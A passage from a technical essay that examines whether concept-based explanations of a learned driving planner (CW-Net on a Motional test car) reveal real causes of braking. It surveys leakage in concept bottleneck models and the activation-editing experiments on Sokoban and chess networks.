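DriveIRL's trajectory generator ignores other objects, so removing a cone could not change the candidate paths. A route that ended too early, or a map error at that place, could leave the planner with only halting paths, and the car would then stop in both runs. ASV could also peak, because the display shows the activations for the chosen path, and a path that halts probably resembles the "approaching stopped vehicle" examples more than one that continues.

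The safety system is a plausible cause because of the software that connected CW-Net to the car. *Lab2Car* (Heim, Suárez-Ruiz and colleagues, 2024) describes a wrapper that Motional built to put unproven planners on real roads. The wrapper treats the planner's path as a rough sketch. It uses this sketch, the map and the predicted movements of other road users to set limits on where the car may be at each moment, and then computes a new path within those limits. If the map wrongly marked a patch across the lane as undrivable, Lab2Car would stop the car in front of the patch whatever the planner's path, with or without a cone. The slowing would then feed back into the planner and might raise ASV.

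Lab2Car has several settings. The loosest ignore obstacles, and the strictest makes the car stay behind anything that will cross its path. The CW-Net preprint doesn't specify which setting the crew used, so a reader can't judge how likely it is that Lab2Car caused the stop. The crew could have checked, because their screen showed the planned path as a green line. If that line ended beside the cone from the start of the braking, the stop came from the planner.

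### Overwriting ASV at the same spot

To separate ASV from other possible causes of the stop, an engineer has to change ASV while keeping the scene the same. The engineer could take the recorded scene from the moment when a stopping path first scored highest, and replace ASV on all 146 candidates with its value from a little earlier, when the car was still driving normally. Rerunning the last layer of CW-Net would show which path now scores highest. If the car keeps driving on that path, the decision to stop depended on ASV at that moment. If it still stops, the engineer would next check which candidates were available and which other concepts favoured stopping. This test needs only the recording.

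A live test would establish more, because the car's actions change its later inputs. Overwriting ASV at a single moment might only delay the stop until another concept caused it, so the engineer would keep ASV low for the whole approach. This would normally be dangerous, since it disables part of what makes the planner brake. It would have been fairly safe beside the cone, because the lane ahead was empty and a safety driver had a foot near the brake.

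The reverse edit would also be worth making. On a stretch the car normally drives straight through, the engineer could raise ASV to the value it reached at the cone. If the car stopped, high ASV would be enough to stop it in at least one more place.

CW-Net can use a function called a softmax to turn its classifier's outputs into percentages that add up to 100, which complicates these edits. Lowering ASV before the softmax raises the percentages of all the other concepts, so a change in the path might be due to one of those. Lowering it afterwards leaves percentages that add up to less than 100, and the scorer was not trained on such inputs. An engineer could try both edits and see whether the results agree.

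Kenny and colleagues report no edit of this kind. Their further evidence is that ASV spikes above 0.5 correlated with drops in speed across all their tests, and they call ASV a powerful predictor of braking. Such a predictor is useful to a safety driver, but it would work equally well if slowing down raised ASV, or if a lack of forward paths both stopped the car and raised ASV.

CW-Net's design gives the ASV explanation some independent support, because the cone runs used the main layout, in which only concept activations reach the scorer. So if a path that kept going was available and the planner rejected it, the activations determined that choice, and ASV is the most likely cause among them because it peaked both times. Both conditions are easy to check from a log of the run. Without that check, ASV is a good candidate that nobody has tested directly.

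### Moving away from the parked cars

In the second situation, the car repeatedly stopped shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone and would not go on. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display showed a high reading for "close to another vehicle" (CLOSE), and cars were parked beside the lane. The driver took the wheel, moved the car farther from the parked cars and switched self-driving back on. CLOSE fell and the car set off. Kenny and colleagues took this as confirmation that the nearby vehicles had made it stop.

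This manoeuvre changed several things besides the distance to the parked cars, and any of them might have freed the car. It changed the car's position in the lane and perhaps its angle to the route, both of which the generator uses to draw its candidate paths. The driver had also switched self-driving off and on again. The car's recent positions, which DriveIRL takes into account, now showed it moving rather than stationary.

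The last possibility is worth taking seriously because planners like this one have trouble setting off. In simulation, the planner under CW-Net did slightly worse than the best competitors when starting from a standstill. Heim and colleagues saw a similar problem with another learned planner, Urban Driver, which repeatedly stopped on the test track and then kept producing plans to stay there.

A crew could easily separate these explanations. First the driver would switch self-driving off and on without moving the car. Then the driver would roll the car forward by the same distance, keeping it just as close to the parked cars. The cleanest test would leave the car where it was and drive the parked cars away, because that, like lifting the cone, changes only the factor being tested.

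Even a perfect version of the test could not have shown that CLOSE stopped the car. According to a footnote in the preprint, this situation used the variant of the architecture with a parallel concept readout, so overwriting CLOSE would have changed only the number on the screen. At most, the parked cars both made the planner stop and raised CLOSE.

Even then, the display would be useful, since it would have pointed the driver to the right feature of the road. Kenny and colleagues also fitted a relation between CLOSE and speed over all their tests, and it accurately predicted when the car would stop and start in this event. This illustrates how well an activation can predict a car's movements without influencing them.

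### The cyclist and the backup brake

In the third situation, the crew tested whether the car would stop safely for a cyclist who crossed its path, swayed in front of it or stood still. The driver approached and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe. The car stopped every time, but the activation for "close to cyclist" (BIKE) stayed below 1 percent throughout. The driver gradually noticed the low activation and became more careful, switching on self-driving at lower speeds in later runs.

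A later analysis showed that the driver was right to worry. The perception system had detected the cyclist, but the planner had no suitable input features for cyclists and chose paths that would have hit the rider. Other, rule-based systems in the car overruled the planner. MIT News describes the override as an emergency braking procedure that took effect when the car got too close.

The BIKE reading was worth displaying here because it was the only sign of trouble, but the reading alone could not have shown the driver what the trouble was. A planner might brake for cyclists through some other concept, such as CLOSE, while its BIKE activation stayed low because the classifier had learned the label badly. That planner would be safer than the one on the test car but would have the same BIKE reading. Only the analysis of the planned paths distinguished the two cases, though MIT News credits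 the explanations with revealing that the model was not properly configured to detect the cyclist.

Kenny and colleagues give two explanations in the preprint for why BIKE stayed low. When describing the test, they blame the missing input features. In their conclusion, they suggest that the training data may have had too few scenes with cyclists, or that a training technique for rare cases had not worked. These explanations call for different fixes, because more examples of cyclists won't help if the planner receives nothing that distinguishes a cyclist from an empty road.

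Backup systems can account for much of how a car drives. Heim and colleagues ran the planner Urban Driver through 1,602 half-minute snippets of recorded driving in simulation, using different settings of the Lab2Car wrapper. When the wrapper followed the planner's path and ignored all obstacles, the car covered 215 metres on average and had 0.057 front collisions per snippet. When the wrapper was set to stay behind other road users, the distance fell to 112 metres and the collisions to 0.010. The planner was the same in both cases, so reading concepts inside it would not have revealed why the car drove more slowly.

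The same team shows how to tell which part did the braking. On a private track, they first ran Urban Driver with a setting that accounted for the map but not other vehicles. The safety driver had to take over twice because the car was not stopping for a vehicle ahead. The engineers then replayed those moments in simulation with both the track setting and the stricter one. The planner's path would have ended in a collision, and the stricter setting would have prevented it. This is a counterfactual test of the backup system, with the scene and the planner held fixed. Heim and colleagues also recommend comparing the planner's path with the wrapper's final path, since a gap between them reveals a fault that the wrapper has masked.

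Engineers could have run both checks on the stop at the cone. They have more reason to suspect a backup system when the planner fails to brake for a real hazard, as with the cyclist, than when a car brakes for nothing. But safety rules also produce false alarms, and people in the car can't tell the resulting stop from a planner's phantom stop.

### "A given concept triggered it"

Tomov wrote that if the car brakes, it is because a given concept triggered it. The cyclist is a counterexample, because the car braked without any concept triggering it. Tomov says later on the same page that a backup system was responsible. In the second situation, CLOSE can't have triggered anything because it wasn't connected to the scorer. Of the three situations, only the cone might fit the statement, but the decisive experiment is missing there.

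One could defend the narrower claim that the concept activations account for the planner's choice when CW-Net is wired in its main form and the planner picks a braking path over an available path that kept going. To tell whether a particular stop meets those conditions, an engineer needs to know which version was running, which candidate paths the generator offered, and whether the car followed the path the planner chose. A safety driver can't work that out in the moment from a column of percentages, and is likely to read the statement as covering every stop.

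Tomov could fairly reply that he was describing the planner and not the whole car, since the sentences around the quotation are about the vehicle's "final decision-making system". But the difficulty would remain for the car as a whole, because the people in it experience the braking and not the plan.

### What the online studies measured

Kenny and colleagues also ran an online study with 120 participants, who followed simulated versions of the three situations. One group received CW-Net's explanation, and the other received a generic one so that both had about the same amount to take in. Participants then rated how far they agreed with the driver's first theory, for example that the cone had stopped the car. Agreement averaged 3.37 (standard deviation 1.63) in the CW-Net group and 5.46 (standard deviation 0.89) in the control group.

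The difference is large, about 1.6 standard deviations, and very unlikely to be due to chance. Ratings also varied much more in the group that saw the concepts, so the explanation seems to have affected some people a great deal and others only a little.

The study measured what people believed. The researchers had decided beforehand that the driver's theory was wrong, and they counted lower agreement with it as a better understanding of the car. For the cone that was justified, since the removal test had refuted the theory. But participants could give up the false theory without learning the true one. Reading "approaching stopped vehicle" on the screen gives them a reason to doubt the cone whether or not ASV had any effect, and a made-up concept might have lowered their agreement just as much. Kenny's team did not test this by showing another group false but plausible concepts.

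The *Nature* version of the paper includes further studies. According to The Rundown's newsletter article *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*, one online study involved nine experts from Motional and 30 non-experts. A separate study of situational awareness compared concept explanations with information about speed and steering, and analysed 99 participants who had passed attention checks. Participants predicted the vehicle's behaviour better when they had the concepts, including during surprising events.

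These designs improve on the first study because a prediction can turn out right or wrong, whereas researchers have to mark agreement with a theory against their own opinion. Speed and steering are also a tougher comparison than a generic explanation, because they give real information about the car. According to The Rundown's summary of the researchers' project page, the tests covered few scenarios and only one type of planner, and drivers needed time to make sense of the percentages.

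Better predictions are still not evidence that the concepts cause the driving. In the 99-person study, the recordings came from public roads, where a person drove the car by hand. If participants were predicting how the car in those recordings would move, the concepts helped them anticipate the decisions of a human driver, who was not using CW-Net.

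## Whether a concept activation means what its label says

Suppose an engineer had run the missing experiment at the cone by overwriting ASV ("approaching stopped vehicle") with a low value, and the car had driven on. This would prove that ASV was a cause of the stop. But the name would still misdescribe what had raised ASV, because there was no vehicle on that road. People choose the names of concept activations, and a planner can base its decisions on an activation whose name is inaccurate.

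### CW-Net's concept scores

Kenny and colleagues scored how well CW-Net's classifier recognises its concepts. Precision is the share of a concept's positive readings that are correct, and recall is the share of real cases that the classifier picks up. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum, and runs from 0 to 1. In the preprint, the mean F1 is 0.31. ASV has a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.89, which gives an F1 of about 0.33, close to the mean. CLOSE ("close to another vehicle") has a precision of 0.10, and BIKE ("close to cyclist") has an F1 of 0.00.

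In the DriveIRL data, 8.4 percent of recordings involve approaching a stopped vehicle. If the same share held here, 84 recordings in 1,000 would be real cases. By a rough estimate, a classifier with ASV's scores would flag about 75 of them, along with about 300 other recordings. A high ASV reading would therefore raise the chance of a stopped vehicle from 8 percent to 20 percent. A low reading would cut it to about 1.5 percent, because only 9 of the 626 unflagged recordings would be real cases.

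The display is thus much better at ruling out a stopped vehicle than at confirming one. Someone who sees a high ASV reading and says "it stopped because it saw a stopped vehicle" will be wrong about the vehicle roughly four times out of five, even if ASV caused every stop. The rate could differ, because ASV may be more or less precise when the car brakes. Some errors may also be mild, since DriveIRL's definition requires the car to come within 10 metres of the stopped vehicle. If CW-Net's labels use that definition, a high reading prompted by a van 12 metres away counts as a false alarm.

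### What a failed concept tells an engineer

Kenny and colleagues reply that a failed concept is useful information. BIKE is a good example. The classifier's input is the original planner's frozen encoding, so if it recognises practically no cyclists, the encoding may contain nothing about them. This was true of the test car, whose planner had no suitable input features for cyclists. An engineer could have suspected this from the zero score before the car encountered a cyclist.

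But a classifier can also fail because it had too few examples, poor labels or too little capacity, and none of these is a fault in the planner. Training a larger network on the planner's full input, with the same labels, can help separate these causes. If that network recognises cyclists, the information was available, and either the encoding lost it or CW-Net's classifier couldn't extract it. If the larger network fails too, the problem is probably in the input or the labels.

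The reply is weaker for ASV, which fails through false alarms. Its high recall suggests that the encoding contains information about stopped vehicles. Its low precision shows that other things also raise ASV, but an engineer can't identify them from that figure. Kenny and colleagues traced another braking event involving ASV to a fault in the trajectory generator, which produces the planner's list of options. A driver who trusted the label would have looked for a vehicle on the road.

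Faulty labels could produce such false alarms. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the pattern of labelling errors matters as well as their number. Random errors can cancel out in training, but a classifier learns consistent ones, such as clouds being marked wherever there is sky. If CW-Net's labels came from DriveIRL's whole-drive tags, scenes from well before the car neared the stopped vehicle would also be labelled ASV, and the classifier would learn whatever those scenes have in common.

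A concept's label can also become less accurate in a new setting. Schmalwasser and colleagues bound a concept's error in the new setting by its error in the old one plus a term for how different the two settings are. To estimate that term, they train a classifier to tell data from the two settings apart. The more easily it does so, the less they trust the concept. Motional's crew drove on a closed course and a private lot, which probably looked unlike most of the training data, so the scores may overstate the accuracy of the concepts the crew saw on the screen.

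### Two ways to say "stopped vehicle ahead"

CW-Net's planner drives about as well as the original, even though its scorer receives only concept activations and its classifier recognises most concepts poorly. One possible explanation is leakage, where an activation carries information beyond its label and the scorer uses that information.

An invented planner has one ASV activation, c, per scene. The car comes up behind a parked van and can stop or go round it. After training, the classifier outputs c = 0.90 when the other lane is busy and c = 0.80 when it is clear. The scorer gives stopping a score of 20c − 17 and going round a score of 0.

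| Scene | ASV | Label shown | Score for stopping | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van ahead, other lane busy | 0.90 | Stopped vehicle ahead | 1 | Stop |
| Van ahead, other lane clear | 0.80 | Stopped vehicle ahead | −1 | Go round |
| Same scene, ASV set by hand to 1.00 | 1.00 | Stopped vehicle ahead | 3 | Stop |

With a cut-off of 0.5, this classifier makes no mistakes. ASV also passes a causal test, since editing it changes the path. But the choice between stopping and passing depends on the state of the other lane, which no displayed concept names. The scorer gets that information from the first decimal place of ASV's activation.

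Training can easily produce such a code. Under the usual logarithmic loss, an output of 0.90 for a true concept gives a loss of 0.105, and an output of 0.80 gives 0.223. Using the lower value as a signal therefore adds only 0.118 to the concept loss, and training will favour it if the signal reduces the driving loss by more. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation "sufficient" if it keeps all the information about a concept and "minimal" if it keeps nothing else. Training on concept labels rewards the classifier for being sufficient but doesn't require it to be minimal.

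### Digits without fours or fives

Researchers established leakage on image classifiers and small artificial datasets. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) trained networks to grade arthritis from X-rays using one clinical concept instead of ten. If a bottleneck passes on only its concept, such a network should do about as well as a predictor given that concept's true value. Predictors given the true value had errors between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept, while networks whose two stages were trained together had errors between 0.44 and 0.50. Adding the other nine concepts reduced the error only to 0.42, so the single activation was already carrying nearly everything those networks used.

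This joint training rewards the first stage for encoding information about the answer alongside the concepts, and CW-Net's two losses do the same for its classifier. Margeloiu and colleagues found a much smaller gap when the first stage learned its concepts without access to the final task.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, then showed that separate training doesn't prevent leakage. Their networks classified handwritten digits as odd or even using two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five". The researchers removed every four and five from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no" and a predictor using those values could only guess. They trained the concept stage first and froze it. A second network trained on its outputs was right 69 percent of the time.

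It could do this because a graded activation depends on how far an image lies from the boundary between "four" and "not four". Some digits that aren't fours look more like a four than others, and that ordering carries information about which digit each one is. The "four" activation correlated at −0.72 with the main direction in which the images varied, and that direction alone separated odd from even digits with 86 percent accuracy.

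Mahinpei and colleagues found that a model also predicted accurately from meaningless concepts, each defined by a random boundary through the space of images. With 100 of these concepts, graded activations gave 92.39 percent accuracy on the odd-or-even task, and hard activations, which are either 0 or 1, gave 78.27 percent.

The problem is worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another task, the answer was yes if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the network had concepts for only two of them. When those two have the same sign, they determine the answer, and when they don't, yes and no are equally likely, so their true values allow at most 75 percent accuracy. Jointly trained networks exceeded 90 percent by encoding information about the third number in the two named activations. Driving is surely more like this case than one with a complete list, since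 the right path depends on many details that no short list of concepts includes.

### Correcting a concept by hand

The hand corrections that Koh and colleagues proposed can also test whether labels fit. If a network uses its concepts as their names imply, giving it the true values should improve its answers, or at least not worsen them. In the invented planner, setting ASV to its true value of 1.00 makes the car stop behind a van it could have passed, because the correction erases the hidden signal about the other lane.

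Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found the same effect in two networks that recognised every concept and got every answer right. Concept accuracy, the figure developers most often check, was therefore the same for both. The researchers had trained both networks on computer-drawn shapes, but gave one ten times as much weight on matching the concept labels. When they replaced all the concept activations with their true values, that network was as accurate as a final stage trained on true concepts, while the other was 67 percentage points less accurate.

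A fall in accuracy after correction is therefore strong evidence of leakage, but Parisini and colleagues warn that good performance after correction doesn't rule it out. Corrections can also mislead if they set an activation to exactly 1 when the network was trained only on values around 0.8 and 0.9. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* avoided this when testing a leaky model by setting each activation to its average over training images with the same label. A tester who forces a planner's activation on or off should do the same.

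### Leakage scores, shuffled labels and swapped parts

Parisini and colleagues also measure leakage directly. For a concept with true value c and activation ĉ, and a correct answer y, their concepts-task leakage score is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y))

Here I is mutual information, how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and H(y) is the uncertainty in y before the concept is known. Suppose we consider only the invented planner's scenes with a van ahead, and y is the right choice between stopping and passing. The score is 1 because the true label is always "yes" and gives no information about y, while the activation fully determines it. Across eight datasets, the score's correlation with the accuracy lost after full correction ranged from 0.49 to 0.84.

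A model can score low because its decision doesn't depend on its concept activations. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs, with one training run each. The lowest-scoring design predicts its answer from the image rather than from the concepts, and it scored 0.0017, against 0.0523 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. Its concept activations don't need to carry extra information, because the decision doesn't pass through them. A parallel concept readout in a planner could score well for the same reason, so interpreting the score requires first checking whether the planner's decision passes through the concepts.

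A simpler test is to shuffle the labels. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* retrains each network after giving every image the concept labels of another, randomly chosen image. Each concept still occurs as often and in the same combinations, but the labels no longer describe the image. If the retrained network still gets good answers, its activations must carry information other than the concepts. In these tests and in tests with true concept values, a model that takes its concepts from a pretrained vision-language network leaked strongly, while the paper's own model showed no sign of leakage.

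Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained several networks on the same concepts and then connected the concept stage of one to the final stage of another. The mixed network should still work if an activation means the same thing in both, but it shouldn't if the activations carry a private code like the one in the invented planner. On photographs of 200 bird species, ordinary jointly trained networks lost only 0.49 percentage points after the swap. On drawings of coloured shapes, networks trained with little weight on the concept labels were nearly perfect with their own parts but fell to chance when mixed.

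The bird result is less informative about planners than the shapes result. As Margeloiu and colleagues point out, every training photograph of a bird species has the same concept labels, so the labels nearly determine the answer. Final stages given the true concepts were right at least 98.2 percent of the time, so a hidden code could add little accuracy.

### Hard activations

In the invented planner, rounding activations to 0 or 1 before the scorer receives them would remove the code, so the car would stop behind the van even when it could pass. Parisini and colleagues found leakage scores close to zero in hard networks whose two stages were trained separately. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) reports that some weaker leakage remains with binary concepts. Systematic errors can cause this. If ASV comes on for four false cases for every real one, a scorer can learn to use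 whatever the false cases share, and rounding doesn't remove that pattern.

Hard activations would also work poorly in CW-Net. Seven yes-or-no concepts allow only 128 combinations, too few to give each of 146 candidate trajectories a different score. Eight would be enough in principle, but ordinary driving concepts are unlikely to separate a firm brake from a slightly softer one. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that networks can lose much of their accuracy when the prediction has to rely on the bottleneck alone. A planner's designers could get some precision back while keeping the labels accurate by using concepts that are themselves quantities, such as the distance in metres to the next stopped vehicle, because the decimals would then be part of the label's meaning.

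### Changing parts of the scene that shouldn't matter

An activation can also respond to the wrong part of the input. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2024) call a concept local if part of the input is enough to determine it, as a bird's tail determines "tail colour". Changing the rest of the input should not change the activation. In one test, they blacked out either the relevant body part or an unrelated one. On the bird photographs, covering the relevant part changed the activation by 0.113 on average, and covering an unrelated part changed it by 0.107. A network could still identify the colour of a covered tail, apparently from the head or body.

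Natural correlations explain this, because birds with a certain head usually have a certain tail. Raman and colleagues prove that when a concept correlates strongly enough with others, a network can predict it from them alone with few errors. But locality also failed without such correlations. They made images in which each position held a triangle or a square, independently of the others, and trained networks that recognised every shape. They then searched for changes outside a shape's position that would alter the activation for that shape as much as possible. In the deepest networks, these changes moved the activation by more than 0.9 on a scale of 0 to 1.

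The choice of test strongly affects the result. In the deepest of these networks, blacking out the relevant shape moved the activation by 0.5, compared with only 0.05 for another shape, so a tester who used only masks would have found little wrong. The targeted search produces pictures that no camera would take. For a planner, changes that could happen on a road are more informative about everyday driving, while extreme changes show how far the network can go wrong.

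Testing ASV takes some care because "approaching" depends on the car's own speed and path as well as on the other vehicle. A fair test would keep all three the same and add something irrelevant, such as a parked car on the far side of a divided road. The tester also has to be sure that the change doesn't alter the concept's true value. *Interpretable but Fragile?* (2026) counts how many concepts flip when software alters an image, and notes that the count includes flips where the alteration did change the true value.

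The cone runs on Motional's car happened to include a small locality test. ASV passed because it peaked both with and without the cone, but this is weak evidence if the planner had no information about cones.

### Which checks have reached planners

| Check | Result that counts against the label | Where researchers ran it | On CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force an activation on or off | The path doesn't change, or changes in a way the label doesn't imply | Simulated flying and car racing, by swapping values between situations | None reported |
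| Correct concepts by hand | Performance falls | Images and small datasets | None reported |
| Retrain on shuffled labels | Performance stays high | Images | None reported |
| Swap concept stages between networks | Performance falls | Images | None reported |
| Change an unrelated part of the input | The activation changes | Images | Only the cone, by accident |

In the flying and racing tests by Rountree and colleagues, concepts labelled inactive still affected the controls. These tests are the closest evidence to driving, and they suggest that the problems found in image classifiers also occur in networks that steer.

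Shuffling the concept labels would be the easiest check to add to CW-Net. Kenny and colleagues could retrain the classifier and the scorer with each scene's concept labels taken from another scene at random, then test the retrained network on the same driving benchmark. If it drove as well as before, the good driving scores would not depend on what the concepts mean.

Correcting the values by hand is harder, because the planner couldn't choose a path if every candidate in a scene had the same corrected values. An engineer could instead find a scene where ASV is high with no vehicle ahead, and replace its ASV values with those from a similar scene where ASV is correctly low. In the cone example, the car should then drive on. If it still stops, either something other than ASV is causing the stop or the other activations encode the same false detection under different labels.

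## Concepts found inside a planner, tested by editing its activations

Unlike CW-Net, most learned planners have no concept layer to edit, and their internal state is a long list of unlabeled numbers. To test a concept in such a planner, researchers first train a probe to read it from the internal state. They then use the probe to work out how to edit the state, run the rest of the network, and check whether the agent acts differently. Koh and colleagues found that it is hard to change only the probed concept, and later researchers have only partly solved this problem.

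### Reading a direction and editing along it

A linear probe multiplies each number in the internal state g by a weight and sums the results. If w is the list of weights, the reading is w · g, and a high reading means the concept is probably present. The weights also define a direction, because moving the state along w raises the reading more than any other move of the same length.

With ŵ standing for w scaled to length 1, the common edits are:

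- add: g′ = g + αŵ, where the tester picks the strength α
- remove: g′ = g − (ŵ · g)ŵ, which brings the reading to zero
- swap: g′ = g + (ŵ · g₂ − ŵ · g)ŵ, which copies the reading from another scene with state g₂

If a planner's state is g = (3, 1) and the concept's direction is ŵ = (0.6, 0.8), the reading is g · ŵ = 2.6. Subtracting 2.6ŵ removes the concept and leaves (1.44, −1.08), which has a reading of 0. If another scene has a reading of 0.6, swapping that reading in gives (1.8, −0.6). Researchers can also copy a whole component from another run, which needs no probe. They call both kinds of copying activation patching.

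Almost any large change to a network's activations alters what it does, so a changed action alone is weak evidence that the planner uses the concept. The usual control is to push the activations the same distance in a random direction. Suppose pushing along "stopped vehicle" makes a car brake in 90 scenes out of 100, and random pushes do so in 85. The planner then brakes in response to almost any push, and the concept explains little of the braking. The new action should also match the concept, so an edit along "turn left" should produce left turns rather than just any departure from the plan.

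### Redirecting a Sokoban player

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error over 250 million moves, without a built-in model of the game or a search procedure. Each of the network's three layers keeps 32 numbers for every square of the 8 × 8 board, and the network updates them three times before each move.

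The researchers guessed that the network plans with two concepts. One is whether the agent will step onto a given square again, and from which direction. The other is whether it will push a box off that square, and in which direction. Each concept has five possible values (up, down, left, right and never). The probe for a square received only that square's 32 activations, so it had just 160 weights and could hardly compute a route by itself. The probes were trained on 3,000 games and tested on 1,000 others, and they predicted the concepts far better than similar probes that received the raw board.

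The readings, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, the readings predicted its later moves increasingly well. These results fit a network that plans, but a parallel process with no influence on the moves could produce the same readings.

Bush and colleagues therefore built levels with a short route and a long one. Without an edit, the agent takes the short route. They added the probe's "never" vector to every square of the short route, at every step, and a direction vector to the first square of the long one. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. They tested 200 levels where the agent had two ways to walk and 200 where it had two ways to push a box. They took the vectors from five separately trained probes and used five random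 probes, scaled to similar length, as the control. The table gives average success rates in percent, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Edited layer | Walking route, trained probes | Walking route, random probes | Box route, trained probes | Box route, random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 (0.5) | 33.7 (32.7) | 56.2 (1.4) | 31.5 (13.9) |
| 2 | 90.1 (1.9) | 29.8 (36.8) | 72.7 (1.1) | 30.9 (25.8) |
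| 3 | 98.8 (0.0) | 27.8 (37.9) | 80.6 (2.4) | 4.1 (5.4) |

The trained probes outperformed the random ones everywhere, but the random ones did surprisingly well, and their success rates varied widely. For walking routes in layer 3, the random probes' five success rates averaged 27.8% with a standard deviation of 37.9 percentage points, so at least one random vector must have sent the agent the long way round in more than two-thirds of levels.

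This may be because the edit disturbs every square of the short route, and merely spoiling those squares could leave the long route as the only usable one. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, success fell much more for walking routes than for box routes, though it fell for both. They infer that the agent plans its own path largely by avoiding certain squares. The box edits in layer 3 are the most convincing result in the table, because random vectors almost never worked there.

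A further experiment is harder to explain as damage, which might stop a bad move but is less likely to produce a whole solution. In each of its 200 levels, a box stands next to a target at the mouth of a corridor, and another box and target lie at the far end. The agent normally pushes the near box straight onto its target, which blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. It solved most of the levels when given extra steps to compute before moving, but none without them. Adding a vector for "step into the corridor here", or one for pushing the near box out of the way, let it solve levels without the extra steps.

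The corridor results also varied by layer. In layer 2, edits to the agent's planned step worked very well, while edits to the box's planned push did no better than random ones. In layer 3, the box edits worked much better than the step edits. An engineer who edited the box concept only in layer 2 would have wrongly concluded that the network doesn't use it.

### From probe directions to single channels

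A second group studied networks of the same design. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found a causal representation of the plan that predicts the network's actions about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the plan without probes, by inspecting each of the network's 96 channels. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square of the board. In 59 of the channels, which they call path channels, a high value on a square means that the agent or a box will move from there in a particular direction.

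To check these labels, they erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps and let the network recompute each channel from the current board. This kept the values closer to normal than holding them at zero would have. Erasing the memory of the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, and erasing that of the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. To compare groups of equal size, they also erased the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels, which still cut the share by 41.3 percent.

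They then edited channels to change the agent's next action, across 10,000 moves, and compared the results with probe-based edits.

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |
| Channels that hold the next action for the whole board | 99.7% |

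Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that probes find "a predictive, not causal representation". They attribute this to probes giving weight to any channel that helps them predict, including channels that only correlate with the plan. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to a channel that affects the plan and a copy of it that doesn't. An edit of length 1 along the probe's direction then moves the first channel by only about 0.71, because the edit also moves the copy, which has no effect on the plan.

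The conclusion fits agent movement better than box movement, where the probe's score was within the margin of error of the channels' score. Even for agent movement, both scores are low partly because the test included moves on which the agent was pushing a box, when these channels don't matter. The 99.7 percent result reveals little about how the network plans, because those channels feed directly into the stage that picks the action, so editing them is close to overwriting the output.

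A smaller demonstration from the same work is more informative about planning. In one large level, the network extended a path until it hit a wall. Normally, a negative value appears at the wall and spreads back along the path, cancelling it, and the network then finds another route. When the researchers forced the value at that square to be positive, the resulting plan went straight through the wall. They had predicted this mistake from the supposed mechanism, and a random disturbance would be unlikely to produce it.

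### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence of this kind came from chess. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined the network that proposes moves in the engine Leela Chess Zero, running it without the engine's usual search. The network has 15 layers and keeps a separate list of numbers for each square. The team selected 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker version did not, reasoning that these require looking ahead.

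For each puzzle, they made a slightly altered board, for instance with one piece removed, that changed the strong network's answer but hardly affected the weak one's. They then copied the activations for one square from the altered run into the normal run. In layer 10, copying the square where the player's move after next would land lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88, enough to take a 50 percent probability down to 13 percent. As a control, they took the largest effect in each puzzle from any of the 61 squares with no obvious role, and these averaged only 0.55. A probe could also read the best move two turns ahead, counting the opponent's reply as a turn, with 92 percent accuracy.

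An even more selective test removed a single connection between squares. One attention head, a unit that passes information between squares, often carried information from the later move's landing square back to the immediate move's landing square. Setting the attention entry for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. This had a much larger effect than zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together.

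*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) continued with a version of the network that receives only the current board. The original network also receives earlier positions, which makes altered boards harder to construct.

Jenner's puzzles were all ones the network solved. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, studied failures. They fed the state after each layer into the output stage to see which move the network would have made at that point. In 8,648 puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the winning move but the final output was a different move. The look-ahead tests gave similar results on these puzzles and on solved ones, though the effects were somewhat smaller on the failures. In 63.4 percent of the failures, the right move was still ranked first just before the network's last processing step.

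The replacement moves were mostly quiet, while the solutions usually involved a sacrifice. The team suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play, and when they adjusted its state to counter that preference, it recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. The look-ahead was readable and affected the move's probability, but something else determined which move the network chose. An average causal effect over many scenes therefore doesn't explain a particular decision, so an engineer who wants to explain one stop has to make the edit in that scene.

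### Motion forecasts and robot control

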